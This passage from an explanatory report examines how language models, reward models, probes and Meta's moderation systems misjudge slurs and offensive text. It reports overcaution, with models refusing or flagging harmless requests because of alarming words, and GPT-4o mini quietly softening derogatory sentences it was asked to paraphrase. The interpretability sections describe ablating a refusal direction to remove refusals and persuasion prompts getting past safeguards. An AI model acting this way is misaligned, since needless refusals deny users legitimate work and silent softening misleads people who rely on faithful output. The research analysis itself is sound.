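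To correct the bias, Vecchi and colleagues built their own reward model, also called HARM. It takes the separate scores that ArmoRM gives for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and safety, and learns new weights for combining them. One set of weights specialises in offensive posts and another in harmless ones. Training uses pairs of explanations and the formula

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

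where R is the reward. Two explanations with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%. Training adjusts the weights until the explanations written with more information usually have the higher reward.

HARM ranked the stereotype-based explanation above the judgment-based one 79% of the time. This is a success by the researchers' measure, but people preferred the stereotype-based explanation for only 59% of offensive posts. HARM learned the rule that more information is better and applies it more consistently than the people it is supposed to represent.

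We also can't conclude that reward models caused GPT-4o mini to soften its paraphrases, because ArmoRM and URM are open models and OpenAI may have used something quite different. Vecchi and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with either kind of reward model, so the effect on a chatbot's explanations is a reasonable prediction that they didn't test.

### Refusing harmless requests

The most visible mistake is to refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. The *Model Spec* gives two example requests for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should do the calculation if the user asks only for the volume, but refuse if the user says it is for buying enough explosives to build the bomb. As in the sentence tests described earlier, the requests share the word "bomb" and the arithmetic, and differ only in the stated intention.

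When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI tells its models to assume it is good and not to question the user about it before deciding whether to help. OpenAI accepts that this will sometimes help someone with bad intent. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get an answer, though a thief could ask the same question. The answer should describe the methods without explaining how to carry them out.

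XSTest, published in 2024 by a group that included some of HateCheck's creators, was an early test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. It contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as asking how to kill a computer process, along with similar requests that a model should refuse. As with HateCheck, a good result on one kind means little unless the model also does well on the other.

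Vecchi and colleagues point out that RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, draws on XSTest but focuses its safety questions heavily on refusing harmful requests. They think this emphasis may make models too cautious in tasks that require frank discussion of sensitive subjects.

The studies in this section only partly show how common such refusals are. Llama 3 had by far the fewest harmful replies in the study of nine tasks, which could mean that it recognizes harmful text accurately or that it refuses whenever a text looks unpleasant. Chu and colleagues included no harmless passages, which could have distinguished these explanations. They say that excessive refusal wasn't an issue because their passages were so severe, but acknowledge that it could occur with milder material, such as an explanation of what a discriminatory term means.

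Newer models still err on the side of caution in other areas, as in some DailySafe conversations about physical risks. Those conversations weren't about offensive language, so they don't show how often the same models would refuse to translate or explain a slur.

A low refusal rate can also make a model look more faithful to offensive text than it is. GPT-4o mini refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests to paraphrase, or 0.3%, yet it softened more than half of the derogatory sentences in the sample that the linguists checked. If a model refuses to translate the councillor's remark, the newspaper knows it needs to find another translator, but if the model softens the remark, the newspaper could print the translation without noticing the change.

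## What the models' internal activations show

If a model refuses to translate the councillor's remark, it may have misread a harmless request as harmful, or it may have read the request correctly and refused anyway. The refusal looks the same to the user, but the two faults need different fixes. To tell them apart, researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads. Much of this research concerns dangerous requests to chatbots, not slurs, so its findings may not apply to offensive language.

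### Probes, directions and steering

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them, and we can treat the list as a point in space. To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the activations x at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

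is close to 1 for harmful texts and close to 0 for harmless ones. (To get w · x, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results.) Only the probe learns, and the model stays as it was. The weights define a direction, a line in activation space along which harmfulness appears to vary.

A simpler method needs no fitting. Researchers average the activations of the harmful texts (μ₊) and of the harmless texts (μ₋), then take the difference and scale it to a length of 1:

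r = (μ₊ − μ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|.

A text's score is then x · r.

Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 4 if the text contains a slur and 0 if not, and the second is 3 if the text attacks someone and 0 if not. The training texts are hateful posts that all contain slurs, at (4, 3), and harmless posts without slurs, at (0, 0). The difference between the averages is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.8, 0.6). The hateful posts score 5 and the harmless ones 0, so 2.5 is a sensible threshold.

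The newspaper's quotation of the councillor contains the slur but attacks nobody, so its activations are (4, 0). It scores 3.2, and the probe classifies it as harmful. An attack without a slur, at (0, 3), scores only 1.8, and the probe does not flag it. This model's activations contain enough information to classify both texts correctly. The probe misclassifies them because slurs and attacks always appeared together in its training texts.

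A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To find out whether a direction has a causal effect, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and ablation removes whatever lies along it:

steering: x′ = x + αr
ablation: x′ = x − (x · r)r

In the example, steering a harmless post with α = 5 moves it from (0, 0) to (4, 3), where the hateful posts are. Ablation moves the newspaper's quotation from (4, 0) to about (1.4, −1.9), where its score is 0. If the steered model starts refusing harmless posts, the direction has a causal effect. But steering along (0.8, 0.6) raises both the slur activation and the attack activation, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them caused the refusals.

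### A direction for slurs

In *Identifying Slurs and Lexical Hate Speech*, Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam (2023) looked for a direction in the activations of DistilBERT, a small encoder, that separates slurs from their neutral counterparts. They chose 15 pairs of terms for groups defined by ethnicity, religion, gender, class and other traits. For each term, they ran ten Reddit comments through the model and averaged the term's activations. They then used the average difference across the 15 pairs as the direction. They classified a new word as hateful if its activations pointed along this direction and as neutral if they pointed away from it.

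The method classified about 90% of uses correctly for other terms from the same lexicon of hateful words, and 77% for nouns that refer to people in posts from Twitter and Gab. For random nouns, accuracy fell to 55%, and it misclassified 44% of the neutral uses as hateful. Some of its apparent misses weren't mistakes, because the annotators had marked any word that contributed to a post's hatefulness, including "refugee" and "feminist", which name the target without derogating it.

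To see whether the source mattered, the researchers computed the direction again using comments from a forum for Donald Trump's supporters that Reddit later banned for breaking its rules against hate speech and inciting violence. Accuracy on the nouns for people stayed at 77%. They say this confirms the linguistic theory that a slur's meaning is stable across contexts.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Hoeken and colleagues kept only terms they judged hateful in any use, so some of the stability came from their selection. They also averaged ten comments per term, which hides any difference between an insult and a quotation. The average stayed stable, but individual uses may still have varied a great deal. Their method flagged "fruit" in posts that used it as an insult for LGBT people, which suggests such variation. They left reclaimed use of the n-word for future research.

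The same researchers' HateWiC study, described earlier, comes closer to testing stability. When a word was hateful in some sentences but not others, activations often failed to predict whether it was hateful in a particular sentence.

### The same word in different sentences

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes for Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different category of harm. One of them gave the high score to the chef's "cooking weapons". To test the effect of context, the researchers put "knife", "weapon", "minority" and "immigrant" into neutral, harmful and positive sentences. The scores for each word changed with the sentence, so they did not depend on the word alone. But the researchers tested only a few sentences, which they wrote themselves, and published the results as heatmaps, so we can't say how often context moved a score in the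 right direction.

In some of their listed mistakes, context failed to lower a word's score. "Illegal" scored 0.88 in a sentence about a documentary on Prohibition, "threat" scored 0.85 in a forecast of thunderstorms, and "client" scored 0.83 when the client had just adopted a puppy. Other high scores did not involve alarming words. In a set of web texts, "the" and "spokesman" were among the ten highest-scoring words for weapons, and "quantify" and "better" were among the ten for racial hatred. Each probe had learned from only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones, so it could easily have learned chance associations. Average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data from the same sources and 0.65 on new collections.

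The 55 directions were nearly the same. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined variation, and the researchers take this as evidence that harmfulness has one dominant direction. But the probes all used general instructions from a collection called Alpaca as their harmless examples, so some of what the directions share may be what distinguishes Alpaca's instructions from other text.

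The shared direction did have a causal effect. Steering along it raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 89% to as much as 100%, as classified by LlamaGuard 3. Ablating it raised the share only to 91%. After each original probe's direction was ablated, new probes trained on the remaining activations were still 87% accurate on average, so the information wasn't confined to one direction per category.

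### Word-bound and context-bound toxicity

Some kinds of toxicity depend more on individual words than others. Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Probing*, measured this for six attributes that Perspective API scores. They scored each text as a whole, scored each of its words alone, and calculated

word sensitivity = score of the most toxic word − score of the whole text.

A text's word sensitivity is the score of its worst word minus the score of the whole text. If the worst word scores 0.8 and the text scores 0.5, the word sensitivity is 0.3. If the worst word scores 0.2 and the text scores 0.7, it is −0.5. Average word sensitivity was positive for sexually explicit content, profanity and general toxicity, and around zero or negative for insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

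The researchers then ran about 22,000 short texts through more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models. They averaged the activations over each text's tokens and trained probes to predict Perspective's scores from these averages. Across six base models, which have had no training as chatbots, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged up to 0.83, with the highest values in the first third of the layers. Probes predicted word-bound attributes better than threats. Information about context-bound attributes peaked in somewhat later layers, which would make sense if models process individual words first and then combine their meanings.

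The weaker results for threats have other possible explanations. Averaging over tokens suits attributes that depend on single words, but a threat may depend on how the words combine. Threat scores also averaged only 0.04, so the probes had little variation to predict.

The labels limit what the correlation can show. In the HateCheck tests, Perspective flagged most of the harmless sentences that denied or denounced hatred. A probe that predicted Perspective's scores perfectly would make the same mistakes, however well the model itself distinguished sentences denying hatred from sentences expressing it. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may carry Perspective's biases.

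To test causation, the researchers made one OLMo model skip layers that contained a lot of information about toxicity, one layer at a time. The model's output usually became more toxic, especially more profane, but only slightly more threatening. They conclude that information about a prompt's toxicity helps a model avoid toxic replies. That would fit their finding that chatbot versions of the models produced less toxic text than the base versions and carried more information about the toxicity of prompts. But skipping a layer removes everything the layer computes, so the extra toxicity may have other causes.

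### Directions that differ between layers

Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained toxicity probes at many layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using labels from human annotators. For most pairs of layers, the similarity between the probes' directions was below 0.5, meaning they were more than 60 degrees apart. The directions were more alike in the late layers.

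These probes read the activations at the last token, which worked better than averaging over the whole text. The researchers then trained four models to make their activations for toxic texts independent of the probe directions at nine layers. Toxicity fell by 6% to 24%, compared with 2% to 3% for a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge. The directions therefore seem to matter for producing toxic text, but these results don't show whether the models also rely on them when judging someone else's text.

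Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, found a similar pattern for posts about self-harm in four small models. Directions from neighbouring layers were similar (average similarity 0.76 to 0.92), but those from the first and last thirds of a model were much less so (0.14 to 0.38). Their probes worked best in the final layers, whereas Waldis and colleagues found the most information about toxicity in early ones. Part of this difference probably comes from the choice of tokens. Information from the rest of the text takes several layers to reach the last token, while an average over all the tokens includes each word's contribution from the start.

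The probes' accuracy also depended heavily on the data. The best probes had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 on one collection of posts and only 0.70 to 0.82 on another, which contained more figurative language. On the harder collection, the probes missed self-harm posts that used metaphors, referred to pop culture, or discussed the subject in a legal or news context. They wrongly flagged posts by mental health campaigners, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis.

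Whether the missed news posts are errors depends on what the label means. The harder collection labels sensitive content, so a news report about self-harm can count as a positive example. But if the goal is to find people in distress, it is better for the probe not to flag the report. The false alarms are easier to interpret, because the campaigners used the language of a crisis but were not in one.

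A probe and a difference of averages can also give different results. The researchers measured how well a direction separates two groups using Cohen's d, the gap between the groups' average scores divided by their typical spread. Gemma 3 4B had the highest probe AUC on the harder collection (0.82) but the lowest Cohen's d (0.71). A probe can combine weak signals from many activations, so it may do well even where the direction between the groups' averages doesn't separate them cleanly.

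Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found no usable direction for toxicity. They had found directions that controlled whether models called simple factual statements true, and ablating these in the larger models changed nearly every correct answer. They then looked for a toxicity direction using ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Ablating one candidate direction made the output unintelligible. Ablating another, the difference of averages, stopped the model from refusing outright, but it still didn't produce toxic text. That direction may have had more to do with refusal than with toxicity.

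Their failure, which they report in an appendix, doesn't prove that no such direction exists. They also failed to find a usable result for sentiment, although earlier researchers had reported a sentiment direction. If toxicity directions differ between layers, as Atil and colleagues found, erasing one layer's direction throughout the model would remove the wrong direction in most other layers.

A direction's clarity may also depend on the model's training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models with and without text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Probes identified toxic ToxiGen statements better in the model trained with 4chan text, by about one percentage point on average. In that model, about 11 of the 50 vocabulary items closest to its best toxicity direction were toxic words, compared with about six out of 50 in the other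 model.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in each of 13 open chat models that controls refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Other researchers then often treated the refusal direction as a measure of harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models represent harmfulness and refusal with the same direction.

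When someone sends a chatbot an instruction, the software adds a few standard tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. Without these tokens, models refuse far fewer harmful instructions, which suggested to the researchers that refusal forms at these tokens. So they compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the added tokens.

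At each position, they located the cluster of harmful instructions that the model had refused and the cluster of harmless ones it had accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the instructions that the model had handled wrongly:

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
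| Harmless but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

The activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, regardless of what the model did next, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Among the nearby positions the researchers checked, only the end of the instruction showed the harmfulness pattern. They call where a model's activations fall between the clusters its "belief" about harmfulness, but they measured only which cluster the activations are closer to.

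They next computed a harmfulness direction from the clusters at the end of the instruction. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But steering along either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions do different things.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

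The researchers conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the request, and that the refusal direction only triggers refusal phrases. The evidence for the first claim is good. A general push towards refusing would make "Certainly" less likely, so something else must have caused the change to "Certainly".

The cake example is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment. "No" is both the correct answer and a word of refusal, so a model pushed towards refusal would still answer "No" even if its judgment had changed. In the bomb example, the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". This is probably because it makes "No" a more likely answer to almost any question, as the researchers suggest, and not because it made the bomb seem harmless. If so, the answers are poor evidence of the model's judgment.

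A commenter on the team's online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, raised a related doubt about whether the refusal direction really controls refusal, since answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction's effect may be shallow, triggering refusal words without a decision to decline. They expected mixed results if the model could answer freely.

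The summary also reports that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A harmfulness direction computed from requests about weapons might therefore work poorly for hate speech.

### Harmless requests that a model reads correctly and still refuses

The harmless requests that the model refused are the most relevant to over-flagging. At the end of the instruction, their activations were closer to those of other harmless requests, which suggests that the mistake came later, when the model chose its response. A model could likewise represent the newspaper's translation request as harmless and still refuse it.

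Zhao and colleagues built a classifier, Latent Guard, from this. It classifies a request by which cluster the model's activations at the end of the instruction are closer to. It correctly classified many of the harmless requests that the models had refused. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for LlamaGuard 3. The harmfulness signal changed little after the researchers trained models to accept harmful instructions.

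Content classifiers can fail in a similar way when they turn activations into a score and a flag. For example, PolyGuard's threshold seems to have caused much of its over-flagging. If a classifier's activations already separate abusive text from harmless text, its developers may be able to fix over-flagging by changing the threshold or the final step. Otherwise, a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more abuse.

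*HARC* (2026) also finds that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and it describes a training method that couples them so that models resist attempts to get around their safeguards. This should help where a model represents a request as harmful and complies anyway. But it could make some over-refusals worse, because a model that represents a quoted slur as harmful might then refuse the quotation more consistently.

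Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't show how often that happens, because they used plain instructions to a chatbot, not slurs in quotations, denials or jokes between friends.

### When a probe detects something other than harm

Researchers usually train a harm probe by comparing harmful requests with ordinary ones. The two sets differ in vocabulary and phrasing as well as in harm, so a probe can score well by using any of these differences. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested for this in several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but a program that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the same data. Harm and vocabulary were so closely linked in this data that high accuracy couldn't show which one a probe had learned.

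The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for instance, became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged most of these "cleaned" requests. GPT-4o next paraphrased the cleaned requests, which changed their wording but not their harmless content, and most of the false alarms disappeared. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the probes flagged, calculated from the published accuracies:

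| Model | Source of the requests | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes flagged a request about bread that contains no dangerous word, so they were responding to its phrasing. They also responded to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

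The probes also failed on harmful requests from unfamiliar collections. One for Llama 3.1 70B was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but recognised only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Its training data contrasted forbidden questions with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so the probe may have learned to tell questions from commands. That would explain the failure, since AdvBench consists mostly of commands. Shah and colleagues and *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* also took their ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so other harm directions may have the same weakness.

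Wang and colleagues conclude that probes respond to superficial patterns instead of the meaning of harm. This fairly describes the probes they trained, but it doesn't show that the models lack a representation of harm. In the two-activation example, the probe flagged the newspaper's quotation even though the model did represent attacks.

A more recent study, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), had better results on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, where probes clearly outperformed methods that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper concludes that probes "only partly" capture information beyond the words themselves. It also found that a threshold chosen on one collection didn't work on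 another.

### Paired data that would separate words from harm

The way to fix the two-activation example is to add the missing combinations to the training texts. The harmful texts should include attacks without slurs, and the harmless ones should include quoted slurs. The harmful average is then (2, 3) and the harmless average (2, 0), so the difference is (0, 3) and the new direction is (0, 1). With a threshold of 1.5, it classifies all four kinds of text correctly:

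| Text | Activations | Score on the original direction (threshold 2.5) | Score on the new direction (threshold 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a slur | (4, 3) | 5.0, flagged | 3.0, flagged |
| Attack without a slur | (0, 3) | 1.8, missed | 3.0, flagged |
| Quoted slur | (4, 0) | 3.2, wrongly flagged | 0.0, passed |
| Harmless text without a slur | (0, 0) | 0.0, passed | 0.0, passed |

A real version of this test could use the paired sentences described earlier, with each slur and its neutral counterpart placed in the same attacks, denials and quotations. The probe would then be tested on slurs and frames absent from its training data. To cover reclaimed use, the test would keep the message the same and change only the information about the speaker in the model's input. Human ratings would make better labels than "harmful" or "harmless", because the Italian students still found denied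 and reported slurs somewhat offensive.

None of the studies in this section ran that test. Hoeken and colleagues paired slurs with neutral counterparts but didn't compare insults with quotations. Shah and colleagues changed the sentence around a word, but only in a few examples, none of which contained slurs. Wang and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by removing the harm while keeping the phrasing, but their texts were dangerous requests.

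A probe that passed would show only that the model's activations contain the distinction. To test whether a guard model uses it, researchers could steer the model's activations for a quoted slur along the attack direction and see whether the verdict changes from safe to unsafe. They could also ablate the slur direction and check whether the model stops flagging quotations but still flags attacks. If a guard model flags both but a probe can separate them, its developers could first try fixing the step that turns activations into a verdict. If probes failed at every layer, they would have more reason to retrain the model on quoted and denied slurs.

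## Records from deployed moderation systems

Laboratory tests usually give a model the whole text to judge. A social media platform may use word lists, classifiers, language models and human reviewers on the same post, and some of them get only part of it. Some of the most detailed public records of this process come from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations.

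### Five posts that Meta removed and restored

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (decided June 16, 2026) covers five posts from 2025. Meta removed all five under its ban on slurs, then restored them after the Board brought the users' appeals to its attention.

| Country | Post | Meta's reason for restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | Podcast clip in which a drag queen uses a slur for gay men to describe themselves | Self-reference |
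| Germany | Video in which a Turkish speaker walking through Berlin calls themselves a slur for gay men | Self-reference |
| Ecuador | Comment greeting another user with a slur for poorer Indigenous and mestizo people | Ecuadorians often use the word with affection |
| United States | Rap battle in which a Black rapper repeats the n-word and a White rapper answers with a slur for White people | Self-reference, with phrases in the first person |
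| India | Video about a 19th-century revolutionary whose name includes a slur for Dalits | People sometimes use the word to raise awareness of Dalit history |

Meta relied on the speakers' identity in three of the cases, on local use of the word in the Ecuadorian case, and on the purpose of the video in the Indian case. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) and Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) had already dealt with similar mistaken removals.

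It isn't clear whether a person, a program or both removed the five posts. The Board writes only that Meta "initially removed" them, and Meta's response, *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), uses the phrase "upon initial review". Neither account mentions a classifier, a language model, a user's report or an appeal within Meta. The cases show that Meta's process went wrong, but they are not evidence that a classifier was at fault.

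Meta's general practice doesn't settle the question either. In January 2025 the company announced that it would rely less on automation to enforce its hateful conduct rules. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* says Meta now bases removals under these rules on reports from users and partner organisations, but the Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* says Meta may still let classifiers remove posts without human review.

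The Kenyan decision and the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* record more of the steps. The Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, about a Brazilian post, has the same gaps as the June decision.

| Post | What detected it | Who or what removed it | Who upheld the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five posts, April to November 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
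| Brazilian post, September 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Argentine poem, January 2025 | Automated system | Human reviewer | Second human reviewer |
| Kenyan comment, early 2025 | Automated system | Automated system | Human reviewer |

In both of the better-documented cases, a person had the chance to correct the mistake and confirmed it instead.

### When a reviewer sees one image

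The Argentine poem was posted on Instagram as a carousel, a set of images that people swipe through. Its eight images criticised President Javier Milei's government and people who wouldn't join protests against it. The second image contained slurs for gay men and trans women. Meta's system detected that image and sent it to a reviewer, who couldn't see the other seven. The reviewer removed it, and Meta put a strike, or penalty, on the user's account. The fourth image repeated one of the slurs but stayed up because the system hadn't detected it.

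The Oversight Board considered it "virtually impossible" for the reviewer to recognise a permitted use from one image. Meta's policy experts restored the post after reading all eight images. The reviewer was in the same position as a classifier that scores a long text one window at a time, without the framing that appears in another window. A newspaper could have a post wrongly removed for the same reason if it put the councillor's remark on one slide and its criticism of him on the next.

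The Board recommended that Meta show reviewers the whole carousel. Meta said in the November update to its *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025) that it was still assessing whether this was feasible. It argued that reviewers can judge many images without seeing the rest of the carousel, and that longer reviews could create backlogs. Backlogs are a legitimate concern, but Meta could limit them by showing the full carousel only when an image contains a listed slur.

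In the Brazilian case, which the Board decided on April 28, 2026, a user posted nine images honouring older lesbian couples whose relationships other people had passed off as close friendships. Two of the images included a slur for lesbians, but Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur.

The Oversight Board treats this as another example of Meta's trouble with carousels. But seeing the image in isolation can't fully explain the error, because that image contained no slur. Meta's system may have matched a slur in one image and removed another, or a reviewer may have misread the text. The published record doesn't support either explanation over the other. Meta said it restored the image because the image had no slur and the carousel as a whole used the word positively.

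### How a rule with exceptions becomes a word ban

Meta allows people to use slurs to condemn or report them, to describe themselves, or to empower others, as long as the intention is clear. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) describes further exceptions to the slur lists its reviewers use, including discussing a slur, using a word in a different sense, and using it in an explicitly positive way.

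Meta's slur lists are regional because a word can be a slur in one country and harmless in another. Regional teams study how people use a word and collect at least 50 posts containing it, then policy teams assess it. When a reviewer opens a post, software can highlight a listed slur, even one from another region's list. If the reviewer lacks context and sees no sign of an exception, Meta leans towards treating the post as a violation.

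Meta also tells most reviewers not to guess what a speaker meant. They may consider intent when it is "clear on the face of the content", as in Meta's example of a post that says "I denounce the use of [slur]". Few people state their intent so explicitly, and neither the Argentine poet nor the Ecuadorian who was greeting a friend did.

In the notation used earlier, Meta's written rule is f(x, C), where x is the text and C is its context. A reviewer who receives no context has to use a default that depends on x alone. Suppose 100 posts use slurs in permitted ways, but only 30 make this obvious in the part that the reviewer sees. A reviewer who follows the instructions will remove the other 70. An appeal won't help if the second reviewer sees the same part and follows the same instructions.

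Meta defends its approach by saying that guesses about intent invite "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". Low agreement among the annotators of reclaimed posts for IYKYK gives this argument some support. The Oversight Board replies that a post, read as a whole, can make the intention clear without stating it. The Board's argument is stronger in the Argentine case, because the reviewers' main problem was not seeing most of the poem.

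The Kenyan case shows that the slur list itself can also be wrong. A Facebook user's comment mocked a politician's statement as meant for his gullible supporters, using a word that Meta had listed in January 2024 as a slur for Kikuyu people. Because of political tension before the 2027 elections, Meta was running an automated search for listed slurs in Swahili-speaking markets, which found and removed the comment. Experts told the Oversight Board that Kenyans also use the word for anyone who votes out of blind loyalty.

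The Board accepted that both the automated system and the reviewer had followed Meta's guidance. After the Board questioned the listing, Meta took the word off the list in July 2025 and restored the comment, five months after the user posted it. A more capable classifier using the same list could easily have made the same mistake.

### Language models as reviewers

Meta's systems also miss hateful posts whose meaning depends on context. In two posts from May 2025, users in Brazil and Ireland used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys. Meta's classifier classified the Brazilian post as harmless. It took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't confidently identify the language, which was English. Human reviewers then left both up on appeal.

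Meta told the Oversight Board that the causes included ambiguous context, misapplied guidance and a fault that sent the Brazilian post to someone who didn't know Portuguese. A test such as HateCheck wouldn't reveal that routing fault, because its test cases go directly to the classifier.

Language models were not involved in those two decisions. Meta said that since January 2025 it had used them more widely to give a "second opinion", mainly on content that its other systems had flagged for removal. Like the second step in OpenAI's system, this check can prevent the wrongful removal of a reclaimed slur but will rarely catch a hateful post that the first system missed.

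In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on outside companies for review. People would still make the most complex and serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

Meta reported that in early tests one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams did, while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Its other results concerned scams, stolen accounts and the impersonation of celebrities, and none concerned slurs. Meta also said that the systems could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and adapt to slang and niche subcultures, but it gave no accuracy figures for this. A system that can recognise a fake shop from its prices and web address may still fail to recognise an affectionate insult between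 friends.

Meta seems to have shifted content review to AI quickly. In June, Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) cited an Axios story reporting that AI already did half of the company's content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, describes a plan to give AI more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. Hutchinson's headline gives the 90% as a share of staff, which is different from a share of the workload.

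All five posts in the June decision date from before the March announcement, so they are poor evidence about the newer systems.

### The dispute over accuracy

In November 2026 the Guardian published complaints from Meta employees about the change, which Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Employees said the AI systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said users found mistakes harder to fix, because some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size and others had disappeared.

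Meta replied that its latest tests showed the systems making 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, and finding 10% more actual violations.

These accounts can both be true. The employees describe errors they came across, which may be a small share of the total, and they work for a company that has been cutting moderation jobs. Meta gives an average, which can improve while one kind of error gets worse. Suppose human reviewers make 100 wrongful removals, six of them involving slurs. If the new systems make 87, including 12 involving slurs, the total falls by 13% while wrongful removals involving slurs double.

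Neither side gives an error rate for slurs or for any language other than English. In its reply, Meta also omits how many mistakes humans made, which policies it tested and what it counted as a mistake. A system could make fewer mistakes by removing fewer harmless posts, missing fewer harmful ones, or both.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of all removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) emphasises that less than 0.1% of all content was wrongly removed. Both figures can be correct because the second is a share of all content, most of which is never removed. Precision is more relevant to someone whose post contains a slur, though Meta's figure also covers removals for spam, nudity and everything else.

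Meta probably has more specific figures. Its *False Positive Volume* explains that the company measures precision separately for different types of harm before adding up the estimated mistakes. Where it has too few samples for a reliable estimate, it uses the precision of a broader category.

In September 2024 the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the results of its audits of hate speech enforcement in a form that allows comparison between languages. Meta first agreed to share global accuracy data with the Board in confidence, then postponed the assessment. By June 2026 Meta had launched a new measurement system, but the Board was still waiting for the data.

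### Why appeals don't give an error rate

The Board's cases can't supply the missing number. The rate of wrongful removal for slurs would be

wrongly removed posts containing slurs / all removed posts containing slurs.

The June decision adds five posts to the numerator of this fraction but doesn't give the total number of removals. Five errors would be 5% of 100 removals but only 0.005% of 100,000, and there may be other errors that nobody appealed.

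The Board's case selection makes the problem worse. It issued the June and April rulings as summary decisions, which it reserves for cases where Meta has already admitted a mistake. Every post in a summary decision is therefore an error, however often Meta misjudges slurs overall. A count of all appeals would be less biased but still unreliable, because people whose posts broke the rules may be less likely to appeal, and some people with a good case may give up or not know how to complain.

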